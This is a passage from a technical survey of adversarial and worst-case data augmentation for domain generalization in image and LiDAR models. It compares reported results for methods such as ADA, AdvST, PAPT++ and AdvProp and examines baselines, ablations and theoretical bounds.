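| ADA | 38.20 | 13.80 | 40.20 | 24.80 | 4.30 | 24.26 | +0.49 |
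| ME-ADA | 38.48 | 13.56 | 40.66 | 26.05 | 4.42 | 24.63 | +0.86 |
| RandAugment | 41.30 | 13.57 | 41.11 | 30.40 | 5.31 | 26.34 | +2.57 |
| AdvST | 42.40 | 14.90 | 41.70 | 31.00 | 6.10 | 27.22 | +3.45 |
| LEAwareSGD | 42.77 | 15.91 | 44.67 | 33.74 | 6.70 | 28.15 | +4.38 |

Both pixel searches improve average accuracy by less than a point, and both score below ERM on sketches. Every method does poorly on the hardest target, Quickdraw, which consists of hasty line drawings. Even LEAwareSGD mislabels more than 90% of them.

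The bi-level method reaches 28.3% on the same targets, almost the same as LEAwareSGD. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, report 30.0% for STAR, which also receives the name of the target domain, such as "Art Painting", and uses CLIP to steer the classifier's features towards it. This relaxes the single-domain rules, because it requires knowing the target in advance.

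AdvST has a higher reported accuracy than STAR on PACS when the network is trained on photographs. Heidari and Guo claim the best result for STAR, at 60.3%, but they leave out AdvST. Zheng and colleagues had already reported 64.1% for it.

### Corrupted photographs

On CIFAR-10-C, the size of the gain depends on severity, from 1 (mild) to 5.

| Paper | Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
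| Qiao and colleagues | ERM | 87.8 | 81.5 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 56.1 | 73.8 |
| | ADA | 88.3 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 70.6 | 58.3 | 75.7 |
| | M-ADA | 90.5 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 76.4 | 65.6 | 80.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | ERM | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 68.9 |
| | UDIM | 81.4 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| | PAPT++ | 90.4 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 69.5 | 82.3 |

M-ADA's gain grows from 2.7 percentage points at the lowest severity to 9.5 at the highest. Qiao and colleagues report the larger gain as 16.9% because they divide it by ERM's accuracy. ADA's gain of 2.2 points at severity 5 is smaller than its standard deviation over repeated runs (2.5), so it may be due to chance.

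PAPT++ gains 13.4 points on average and M-ADA gains 6.5, but their final accuracies differ by only two points and are level at the mildest severity. The difference in gains comes mainly from the baselines. Xu and colleagues' ERM network mislabels almost a quarter of the barely corrupted images, about twice as many as Qiao and colleagues' ERM network. AugMix, which does no search, averaged 87.7% in experiments by Calian and colleagues, though with a different network.

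### Where the gains come from

PAPT++ raises average accuracy, with very large gains for some source domains and losses for others. The following figures from Xu and colleagues are accuracies on the remaining domains, using a ResNet-50 for PACS and a ResNet-18 for VLCS.

| Source domain | ERM | PAPT++ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, Art Painting | 79.90 | 79.21 | −0.69 |
| PACS, Cartoon | 79.90 | 82.07 | +2.17 |
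| PACS, Photo | 48.10 | 74.49 | +26.39 |
| PACS, Sketch | 59.60 | 81.72 | +22.12 |
| VLCS, VOC2007 | 76.72 | 73.07 | −3.65 |
| VLCS, SUN09 | 57.71 | 75.14 | +17.43 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 58.86 | 77.22 | +18.36 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 44.95 | 71.42 | +26.47 |

PAPT++ improves accuracy most where ERM does badly and slightly lowers it where ERM already does well. Its accuracy barely depends on the source domain, staying between 71% and 77% on VLCS, while ERM ranges from 45% to 77%. We would expect this if the generated pictures, which are much the same for every source, supply most of what the classifier learns about other domains.

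The advantage over other methods is just as uneven. PAPT++ trails UDIM by more than ten points with a ResNet-18 trained on paintings. On OfficeHome, PAPT++ has the highest average, but UDIM beats it by 0.6 points when the source is real-world photographs. For an engineer with one source, the result for the most similar source is more informative than the average, which may not be close to any source's result.

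The drops in accuracy on VOC2007 and Art Painting resemble ADA's drops on USPS in the experiments of Volpi and colleagues. In each case ERM already transfers well, and the added images seem to hurt accuracy more than they help.

### Why the baselines disagree

The gap between the two ResNet-18 baselines on PACS, 57.80% and 49.34%, is part of a wider disagreement among reported accuracies. The accuracies below are all for ResNet-18 networks trained on PACS photographs. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, RSC hides the features the network relies on most, and L2D learns to generate new styles.

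| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.9 | 33.7 | |
| MixUp | 51.6 | | 31.0 |
| RSC | 56.2 | 41.6 | |
| ADA | 52.4 or 40.7 | | 37.8 |
| ME-ADA | 46.2 | | 39.6 |
| L2D | 53.2 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| AdvST | 62.5 | | 64.1 |

The papers report nearly the same accuracy for L2D and AdvST, but their results for simpler or older methods differ by up to 20 points, so AdvST leads ADA by 26 points in one paper and by 10 in another. Zhang and colleagues give two sets of results for ADA. In their main comparison, ADA beats ERM by 6.4 points when trained on photographs and by 2.5 when trained on sketches. In a later comparison of optimisers, ADA trails the same ERM score by 5.2 points when trained on photographs and leads by 19.2 when trained on sketches. ADA's two averages, 61.11% and 61.62%, are close only because these differences offset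 each other.

The RSC discrepancy has a simpler cause, a swap of two columns. Both papers list the scores 56.20% and 41.60%, but Zhang and colleagues assign the higher score to the photo source, while Xu and colleagues assign it to the sketch source. The swap doesn't change the average of 61.8%.

Xu and colleagues' order for the RSC scores seems more plausible given their results for RSC combined with ASR, an adaptive normalisation method, which reaches 54.6% from photographs and 61.6% from sketches. In their order, ASR improves RSC by 13.0 points from photographs and 5.4 from sketches, whereas in the other order it lowers accuracy by 1.6 points from photographs and raises it by 20.0 from sketches. Improvement from both sources would fit with the gains of about three points that ASR brings from paintings and from cartoons. But the combined scores could be swapped too, so only the records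 of the original runs can settle which order is right.

Other entries also look wrong. Xu and colleagues report identical PACS scores for the ITTA method with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues find that MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different pictures, beats ERM on OfficeHome by 7.1 points, but Xu and colleagues, who use the larger network, find that it trails ERM by 15.5 points.

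Training details unrelated to augmentation can affect accuracy as much as the search does. Zhang and colleagues trained AdvST on PACS with four standard optimisers, and accuracy ranged from 62.34% to 67.06%. This 4.7-point range exceeds ADA's gain over ERM.

The SYNTHIA results show how a weak baseline inflates a gain. Volpi et al. and Qiao et al. both trained ERM and ADA on spring highway scenes and tested them on the other two places. The scores are mean intersection over union, averaged over both places and all five conditions.

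| Results from | ERM | ADA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | 16.1 | 23.3 | +7.3 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 35.0 | 36.9 | +1.8 |

ERM scores more than twice as high in the second paper as in the first, and ADA's gain is a quarter as large. M-ADA reaches 37.5 in the second paper, only 2.5 above ERM.

### Choosing settings without target data

A researcher who has one source domain and may not look at target images must fix a method's settings in advance or test them on held-out source images, which are a poor guide to target accuracy. AdvST and ERM differ by only 0.2 points on MNIST, the source, but by 30.8 points on the four target domains. The MNIST scores alone would give almost no reason to choose AdvST over ERM, let alone one AdvST setting over another.

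Choosing hyperparameters by their scores on the target data can greatly exaggerate a gain. Volpi and colleagues tried 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and number of rounds. On SVHN, ADA beats ERM by 3.2 points on average across all 44, but by 6.3 points with the best combination. Reporting only the best would roughly double the apparent gain, and part of the increase would be luck.

Other papers also leave room for this bias. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* varies four settings and measures accuracy on SYN, one of its target domains. Its main experiments use the best value of each setting. Zheng and colleagues write that they did not specifically tune their settings, but their penalty weight is 100 on Digits and 10 on PACS, and their search step size is 0.2, 5 or 1 depending on the dataset. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, state that they used no target data for model selection.

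Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline, which favours new methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed this advantage with DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method on the same datasets, with the same network and the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. ERM then matched the best published results, and no method beat it by more than about one point on average. Their experiments used several source domains for training and did not include ADA or its successors, so the finding isn't direct evidence against the gains above.

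The ResNet-50 results on PACS suggest that the difficulty of beating a well-trained ERM baseline partly carries over to training on a single source. Xu and colleagues compare ERM with 24 methods other than PAPT and PAPT++, and 14 of these score no higher than ERM's 66.9%. UDIM, however, beats ERM by eight points.

Each of these papers proposes a method and reports the best average for it. A re-evaluation by researchers with no method in the comparison, who tuned ERM as much as the other methods, would be stronger evidence than any of these results.

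### How large a gain the results support

Searching over pixels improves accuracy by an estimated one to three points on PACS and OfficeHome, and by too little to matter on DomainNet. Gains can be larger on digits and corrupted photographs, up to about ten points for M-ADA, though its settings may have been chosen partly using test scores. Even the PACS estimate is uncertain, because switching optimisers can change accuracy by more than ADA does.

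The evidence for searches over transformations is stronger. AdvST gains about 9 points on each of PACS and OfficeHome and about 3.5 on DomainNet. RandAugment's lead over both pixel searches on DomainNet also suggests that standard transformations help. The 31-point gain on Digits is a special case, because changes of scale, position and colour account for much of the difference between those datasets.

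Stronger baselines may shrink these gains considerably. With a ResNet-50 on PACS, Zhang and colleagues report 68.27% for AdvST and 71.37% for LEAwareSGD but give no ERM result. Xu and colleagues report 66.90% for ERM with a ResNet-50, which would make the gains only 1.4 and 4.5 points. The two papers may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. AdvST's advantage over pixel searches also depends on training with a single source domain. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth, AdvST scored 81.05%, below ADA's 83.02%.

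The most credible figure for PAPT++ is its 12.5-point gain on PACS with a ResNet-50, because the ERM baseline there is strong. An engineer can expect a much larger gain from a source on which ERM fails, and no gain or a small loss from one on which ERM already works. The 12.5 points also include any contribution from the generator's own training data.

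## Is it the worst-case search that helps, or only the added variety?

A worst-case search produces images that are hard for the current network and also differ from the source images. Either property could raise accuracy on new domains. To tell which one matters, an experiment has to keep the family of changes fixed and vary only whether they are chosen at random, for variety, or for high loss. Few experiments on new domains do this, because most ablations remove the altered images along with the search.

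### The worst of several random changes

The simplest fair test compares two training methods. The first draws several random settings of a transformation for each picture, computes the loss for each, and trains on the one with the highest loss, so the search needs no gradient. The control trains on a single random draw from the same range.

To see what this selection does, suppose 5% of settings give a picture that is hard for the network but still correctly labelled, and another 1% make the label wrong and raise the loss even further. The chosen picture falls into these two groups with the following probabilities.

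| Draws per picture | Hard, label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% |

Ten draws give the network seven times as many useful hard pictures. A hundred draws add no more, and they leave most of the training pictures with wrong labels. If no setting could make a label wrong, more draws would only help.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) compared worst-case and random augmentation, using rotations and shifts, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Training on the worst of ten random settings made networks more robust to worst-case rotations and shifts than training on random settings did. The networks were tested on the same kinds of changes they were trained on, so the result isn't evidence about new domains.

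The evidence on new domains is less direct. The AdvST-ME ablation doesn't include a version that applies the same transformations at random settings. The closest substitute is RandAugment, which AdvST beats by 13.7 points on Digits but only 0.9 on DomainNet. The two methods use different lists of augmentations, so these leads don't isolate the effect of the search. Qiao and Peng compared learned noise with fixed noise, but they didn't tune the fixed version.

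### Variety against high loss in an image generator

PAPT generates images in a variety of styles, whereas PAPT++ searches for high classification loss. Xu and colleagues report that PAPT++ improves on PAPT by 0.71 points on PACS, 0.84 on VLCS and 3.33 on OfficeHome.

These gains don't isolate the effect of the search, because PAPT++ also adds the fixed reference images, passes gradients through more denoising steps, uses a different form of prompt guidance, and replaces Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1.5. It also trains an adapter inside the generator, while Xu and colleagues trained only the prompt vectors in PAPT.

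The PAPT++ ablation is a cleaner test because one version sets the weight on classification loss to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. The figures are accuracies on the remaining domains.

| Source domain | Search off | Search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, Art Painting | 71.73 | 70.01 | −1.72 |
| PACS, Cartoon | 78.92 | 80.45 | +1.53 |
| PACS, Photo | 61.53 | 61.08 | −0.45 |
| PACS, Sketch | 78.50 | 82.18 | +3.68 |
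| VLCS, VOC2007 | 74.20 | 73.07 | −1.13 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 76.84 | 77.22 | +0.38 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 62.68 | 71.42 | +8.74 |
| VLCS, SUN09 | 75.26 | 75.14 | −0.12 |

The worst-case search raises accuracy by an average of 0.76 points on PACS and 1.96 on VLCS, but lowers it for four of the eight sources. The whole VLCS gain comes from Caltech101. Across the other three VLCS sources, the search lowers accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

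Without the worst-case search, PAPT++ scores 72.67% on PACS and 72.25% on VLCS, compared with 72.72% and 73.37% for PAPT. So the other changes did not improve on PAPT by themselves, and PAPT++ outperforms PAPT only with the search. The margins are small, though, and the ablation doesn't include the variation across repeated runs.

On PACS, most of the benefit of the repeated rounds doesn't depend on the search. Training only on the reference images scores 67.49%. Adding the rounds of new images without the search raises this by 5.18 points, and the search adds another 0.76. On VLCS the search contributes more, adding 1.96 points compared with 0.83 from the rounds without it.

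Even this test doesn't hold variety constant, because the search also made the pictures slightly more varied. Xu and colleagues measured how different pictures of the same class look from one another using LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance. It was 0.59 without the search and 0.62 with it. The reference images were the most varied, at 0.67, and gave the lowest accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that visual variety alone does not produce useful training pictures. But the classifier trained on the reference images also went without the later rounds, so variety was not the only difference.

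A stronger search doesn't reliably help more. With a weight of 0.5 on classification loss instead of 0.002, VLCS accuracy is 71.3%, about a point below the score without any search. One reason may be that a strong search picks more mislabelled pictures, as the made-up example suggests, but Xu and colleagues did not count wrong labels at each weight.

### One set of deformations for every car

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) compare learned with unlearned changes more directly in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*. They use scans from *LiDAR*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. They train networks for detection, which means drawing a box around each car, and segmentation, which means giving every point a class, such as car, person or building.

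ADA searches separately for each training picture. Lehner and colleagues instead learn one small set of deformations and apply it to every car.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Fill a car-sized box, 4.6 m long, with a grid of 1,656 arrows 20 cm apart. Each arrow gives a direction and a distance, and starts at a random value of at most 1 cm along each axis.
3. Stretch the grid to fit each car in the training set, move the car's points along the arrows, and adjust the arrows by gradient steps that make the frozen network do worse over the whole set.
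4. Freeze the arrows and train a new network. In each scene, pick one car at random and deform it, keeping its label.

For segmentation, "worse" means a higher loss on the points' true classes. For detection, it means lower confidence in the boxes that overlap the true box.

Three constraints keep the deformed car plausible. Each point may move only directly toward or away from the sensor, as if the laser had hit a slightly nearer or farther surface. No arrow may be longer than 30 cm. Each point moves by a weighted average of its two nearest arrows, with weights inversely proportional to their distances from the point. For example, if a point is 5 cm from an arrow that pushes it back by 20 cm and 15 cm from an arrow that pulls it forward by 20 cm, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the point moves back by 10 cm. Neighbouring points therefore move by similar amounts, which keeps the surface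 smooth.

A car looks different from the front than from the side, so Lehner and colleagues learn a separate grid for each of twelve viewing angles. They learn six versions of each grid from different random starts, for about 120,000 arrows in all. For segmentation, each arrow has a fourth number that changes the *intensity*, the strength of the returning laser pulse, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

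### What learning the arrows adds

Lehner and colleagues trained the segmentation networks on SemanticKITTI, scanned in Germany, and tested them without further training on Waymo, scanned in the United States with a different sensor. The scores are intersection over union, for cars alone and averaged over classes. The first column gives the original network's score on deformed SemanticKITTI cars, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

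| Training | Source cars under attack | Waymo, cars | Waymo, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deformation | | 72.1 | 29.4 |
| Constrained, not learned | 95.8 | 78.8 | 28.9 |
| Learned, no constraints | 28.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Learned, along the laser line only | 61.8 | 69.4 | 28.6 |
| Learned, all constraints | 62.6 | 82.4 | 37.7 |

On cars, unlearned deformations account for 6.7 of the 10.3 points gained. They are hardly adversarial, since the original network scores 95.8 on source cars deformed this way and 96.0 on undeformed ones. Learning the arrows adds the other 3.6 points when all the constraints are in place. Without the constraints, learned arrows do worse than no deformation.

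Learning the arrows seems to help more on the third test set, nuScenes, whose scans have far fewer points. The score for cars is 66.0 without deformation, 63.8 with unlearned arrows and 71.9 with learned ones.

The unlearned arrows may have been a weak control. Lehner and colleagues give the 30 cm limit but not the length of the unlearned arrows. If these kept their starting values, they moved points by a centimetre or two at most, while learned arrows could move them many times as far. The two conditions would then differ in the size of the deformations as well as in whether they were random or searched. Random arrows with the same average length as the learned ones would be a better control.

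The nine-point advantage across all classes has another possible explanation. Waymo's sensor produces different intensity values, and training with the learned arrows makes the network rely less on intensity. A network that never receives intensity scores 37.4 on Waymo without any deformation, almost the same as the full method's 37.7. For cars, however, removing intensity lowers the score to 63.7, so it can't replace the full method there.

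The benefit also depends on the goal of the search. When Lehner and colleagues trained networks with arrows learned to push cars towards a specific wrong class, such as bicycle or motorcycle, the networks scored about 76 on Waymo cars, lower than those trained with unlearned arrows. Each score comes from a single trained network, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

### Arrows learned for another task

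Arrows learned for detection deform a car differently from arrows learned for segmentation. The detection arrows pull one corner towards the sensor and push the opposite corner away, which makes the car look rotated, and this is enough to spoil the predicted box. Rotation doesn't change a point's class, so the segmentation arrows have to make the car look like something else.

Lehner and colleagues used each set of arrows to train networks for both tasks. The segmentation networks in this test did not receive intensity.

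| Arrows used to train the segmentation network | Source cars under attack | Waymo, cars | Waymo, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.7 | 37.4 |
| Learned for detection | 94.5 | 70.8 | 36.3 |
| Learned for segmentation | 86.0 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

The detection arrows barely raise a segmentation network's loss, yet they improve its score on Waymo cars as much as arrows designed to fool it, so high loss on the task was not necessary for this gain. Lehner and colleagues explain that the constraints still keep the deformed cars plausible, so the network trains on new shapes that its other augmentation does not produce. But the detection arrows came from a search that gave them large, coordinated movements, whereas random arrows tend to cancel where neighbours point in opposite directions. The search may have helped here by producing coherent shapes rather than by finding the segmentation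 network's weak points.

Swapping the arrows the other way, from segmentation to detection, works less well. The detector PointPillars has an average precision of 40.9 on Waymo without deformation, 40.7 with segmentation arrows and 44.6 with its own detection arrows. Segmentation arrows do help on damaged vintage and sports cars in a simulated test set, where they raise the score from 22.5 to 28.2, but detection arrows raise it to 30.4. The weak points that the detection search found were not specific to one network, since its arrows also raised the Waymo score of a second detector, which the search had never used, by 13%.

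### When the attack fits each car too closely

ADA alters each image individually. Lehner and colleagues tested two attacks that do the same to laser scans, moving the points of each car separately without keeping them on the laser line. Training on either attack made segmentation much worse.

| Training | Source cars under attack | Source cars, unaltered | Waymo, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deformation | | 96.0 | 72.1 |
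| Separate limit on each point | 11.2 | 77.2 | 24.5 |
| Limit on average movement | 17.1 | 83.7 | 35.5 |
| Shared arrows | 62.6 | 96.0 | 82.4 |

The strongest attacks make the worst training data, and they even hurt accuracy on ordinary source cars. Lehner and colleagues explain that these attacks make cars unrecognisable, so the label "car" copied from the original is misleading. They illustrate this with an example but did not ask people to label the deformed cars. Detection scores on Waymo fell only slightly, to 39.9 and 40.5, compared with 40.9 for ordinary training.

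Sharing the arrows too widely or too narrowly doesn't work either. With one grid for all viewing angles, the detector scores 40.4 on Waymo, and with a separate grid for each of 360 narrow angles, it scores 40.3. Only the twelve-angle version beats ordinary training, with a score of 44.6. The single grid has to suit every angle, so its arrows partly cancel, while the 360 grids overfit the few cars at each angle.

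### Random convolutions and AugMix

Two methods for photographs use no search. *Random convolutions* passes each picture through a small filter whose weights are redrawn at random during training. This scrambles colour and local texture but leaves larger shapes recognisable. *AugMix* applies several short chains of randomly chosen standard alterations and blends the results with the original. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for the original and the blends.

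Zhang and colleagues list random convolutions beside the pixel searches, all with a ResNet-18.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.80 | 43.60 |
| ADA | 61.11 | 44.75 |
| ME-ADA | 60.22 | 45.35 |
| Random convolutions | 62.69 | 44.08 |

Random convolutions beat ADA by 1.6 points on PACS and do better for three of the four sources. On OfficeHome they trail by 0.7 points, entirely because of the product source, where they score 37.45% and ADA scores 44.43%. Changing the optimiser can produce differences of this size, so the table doesn't establish which method is better, but it does show that a random method can roughly match a pixel search without the extra computation.

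Xu and colleagues give results for AugMix and ERM but not for ADA. AugMix gains 7.5 points on PACS, mostly from the sketch source, where accuracy rises from 34.2% to 52.5%. It gains nothing on VLCS, whose domains are all photographs. The ERM baseline on PACS is weak in these results, so the 7.5 points can't fairly be compared with ADA's 3.3-point gain in the other table.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the worst-case search, because random convolutions and AugMix make different changes from ADA. A random filter alters texture across the whole picture, which ADA's fine pixel changes hardly do. This difference may matter more than how the settings are chosen.

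### When a search should beat chance

The argument for searching is that training uses a limited number of pictures, and the classifier learns little from those it already gets right. PAPT++, for example, draws only 112 pictures per round for PACS. The advantage of searching over random sampling grows with the number of settings. To a first approximation, a random step changes the loss by the increase from a gradient step of the same length, times the cosine of the angle between the two steps. With $n$ settings, that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and it is as often negative as positive.

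For the seven numbers in AdvST's longest chains, $1/\sqrt7$ is about 0.38, so random settings often produce a fair share of the available difficulty. For ADA's 3,072 pixel values, $1/\sqrt{3072}$ is about 0.018, and random noise almost never makes an image as hard as a gradient-based change of the same size does. Search therefore has its greatest advantage over random choice in large spaces such as pixels, where only the penalty and the step limit protect the label, and a smaller advantage on a short list of safe transformations.

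The argument for variety is that the network's current weak points may be far from the target domains. In M-ADA's ablation, the reward for unfamiliar pictures added 4.1 points on digits, although it doesn't depend on the classifier's loss. The detection arrows likewise helped with cars that the segmentation network already recognised easily. Adding variety also doesn't favour changes that make a label wrong just because they raise the loss, though random changes can still make some labels wrong.

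The arrows of Lehner and colleagues show how searching a large space can be worthwhile. Each grid contains almost 5,000 numbers, too many for random sampling to coordinate, but the constraints limit how much any setting can change a car. Under these constraints, learned arrows gave better results than unlearned ones, whereas the same search without constraints did worse than ordinary training when tested on Waymo cars.

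## Do the gains carry over to large datasets and natural shifts?

ImageNet contains over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 10,000 images in the MNIST experiments. Most worst-case training at this scale uses *adversarial training*, a simpler search than ADA. It limits the change to each picture directly, often to a few brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and makes new altered pictures for every batch. Changes this small rarely make the label wrong. It is less clear whether training on them helps with much larger shifts, and the answer differs between corruptions and natural images.

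| Test set | Contents | Source of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photos with noise, blur, weather and digital effects | Software |
| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photos with their texture replaced and their shapes kept | Software |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered photos, selected because they are hard | Real photos |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Real artwork |
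| ObjectNet | Household objects that workers photographed at home | Real photos |

Even the last three involve deliberate choices. The makers of ObjectNet, for example, varied background, rotation and viewpoint on purpose.

### AdvProp and separate statistics

In earlier work, training on clean and altered ImageNet pictures together had lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, attributed the drop to *batch normalisation*, a layer that subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. The layer works best when the whole batch comes from similar distributions.

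Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean pictures and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an evenly mixed batch, it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.41. After normalisation, the clean pictures average −0.71 and the altered ones 0.71, so later layers receive two groups centred away from 0. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each group, so both reach the next layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

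1. Alter a clean batch to raise the loss, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main layers and on the altered batch with the auxiliary ones.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The two groups share all the other layers, and the finished network uses only the main normalisation.

The experiments support this explanation. Mixing the two groups under shared statistics lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4. Xie and colleagues also tested AdvProp networks on clean photographs. Switching to the auxiliary statistics lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 73.7% for EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of a family of image networks, and from 85.2% to 83.3% for the much larger B7. Larger networks seem better able to represent both groups in the same way.

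The table below shows the results on shifted images. The ImageNet-C column is a relative error score, so lower is better, and the other two columns are accuracies in percent.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0, ordinary | 70.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| B0, AdvProp | 66.2 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| B7, ordinary | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| B7, mixed with shared statistics | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
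| B7, AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

AdvProp helps against corruptions at every network size, but on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A the gain depends on size. Networks from B0 to B4 gain at most 1.5 points, while B5, B6 and B7 gain between 5 and 7. Separate statistics aren't the whole story on B7, because mixing with shared statistics already brings about half of the gain on ImageNet-C and more than a third of that on ImageNet-A. (The paper's introduction gives the ImageNet-C gain as 9.0 points, but the detailed results support 6.5.)

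*Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method with a ResNet-50. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 6.0 points, so a standard network can also improve on paintings and cartoons. The improvement on ImageNet-C was 6.5 points, the same as for B7.

### How small a change works best against corruptions

Earlier papers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that those papers used off-the-shelf networks trained with perturbation sizes chosen to resist attacks. Kireev et al. varied the size themselves. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training scores 74.5%, averaged over all severities. Training with perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel raises this to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 gives only 73.8%. Larger perturbations lower accuracy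 on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

The adversarial perturbations that work best in training are much smaller than the corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues limited the ℓ2 distance between the original and perturbed images instead of the change to each pixel, a limit of 0.1 worked best. By the same measure, the mildest defocus blur moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.43 on average, and the strongest Gaussian noise moves it by 5.3. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training on small perturbations helps because pushing the nearest part of the decision boundary away from an image also pushes the boundary away in typical directions. Earlier researchers had argued this for Gaussian noise, but it is less certain for fog or blur.

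The gain almost disappears on larger pictures. The following accuracies on corrupted images compare CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Worst case, limit on each pixel | 82.7 | 47.7 |
| Worst case, limit on straight-line distance | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| Worst case, changes in several layers (RLAT) | 84.1 | 48.8 |
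| Random noise on half the pictures | 85.0 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with its consistency term | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with its consistency term, plus RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

Like ADA, RLAT measures changes in the network's features, but it adds the changes directly to several layers, whether or not any image could produce them. It needs only one gradient step per batch and adds 1.0 and 1.8 points to AugMix. AugMix alone, which makes random changes, helps far more than any of the searches alone. The random-noise row overstates that method's robustness, since Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

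Kireev and colleagues chose the main settings using the test corruptions, although they report that separate validation corruptions led to the same results. Accuracy under fog and low contrast fell with every simple method they compared, including adversarial training, but these losses are not visible in the average.

In one comparison, AdvProp's separate batch-norm statistics helped little against corruptions. AdvProp scored 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, and adversarial training without clean images scored 82.7%. AdvProp was more accurate on clean images, at 94.7% compared with 93.3%.

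### A theory in which robustness carries over

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, explain why resistance to small changes might help under a shift. They call a network robust at radius $r$ if the worst change in loss from moving a training picture by up to $r$, averaged over the training set, is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose a shift moves every source picture by at most $r$, and every source picture has a training picture within $r$ of it. Then each shifted picture lies within $2r$ of a training picture, so a network robust at radius $2r$ should have nearly the same loss on both.

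Their theorem makes this precise. Let $W_\infty$ be a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the largest move instead of the average one. If the network is robust at radius $2r$, then with probability at least $1-\theta$,

$$\Big|\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,P_0)\le r}R_P-R_n\Big|\ \le\ \epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

$R_P$ is the average loss on distribution $P$, $R_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training pictures, and $M$ is an upper limit on the loss. Each picture has $d$ pixel values, and $D$ is the largest distance between two pictures, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences.

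The square root accounts for how well the training pictures cover the source, and for images it is enormous. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so if these run from 0 to 1, $D$ can be as large as 3,072. Even at $r=1$, where any picture may turn into any other, the numerator has more than 23,000 digits, while $n$ is 50,000. The printed exponent also depends on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, a choice that shouldn't affect a bound on the loss. A square on $D$ is probably missing, and restoring it would make the term even larger. The bound improves on that of Sinha and colleagues because it doesn't grow with the size of the network, but it gives no usable number for photographs, so its value lies in the argument about nearby pictures.

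Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds a suitable network. They assume that the loss has a single peak within the allowed changes, that training can't get stuck away from the best weights, and that those weights make the worst-case loss nearly zero. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't apply to distant shifts such as ImageNet-R.

Their results on CIFAR-10-C agree with the theory, with adversarial training raising a ResNet-34's accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8% at the highest severity. They report a larger gain on ImageNet-C, from 15.0% to 36.3%, but the baseline looks too low. Without adversarial training, the network scores 74.0% on clean photographs but only 33.7% under changed brightness, which is usually one of the milder corruptions. The 21-point gain is also hard to believe because Kireev and colleagues found a gain of less than one point on ImageNet-100-C, although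 the two experiments use different networks and numbers of classes.

### A theory in which robustness favours shortcuts

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study a linear model that predicts a number from *core* features, which determine the answer, and *spurious* features, which only correlate with it in the source. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\sigma_\theta$ the standard deviation of its error without an attack, and $\epsilon$ the limit on the attack. For normally distributed data, the average worst-case squared error is

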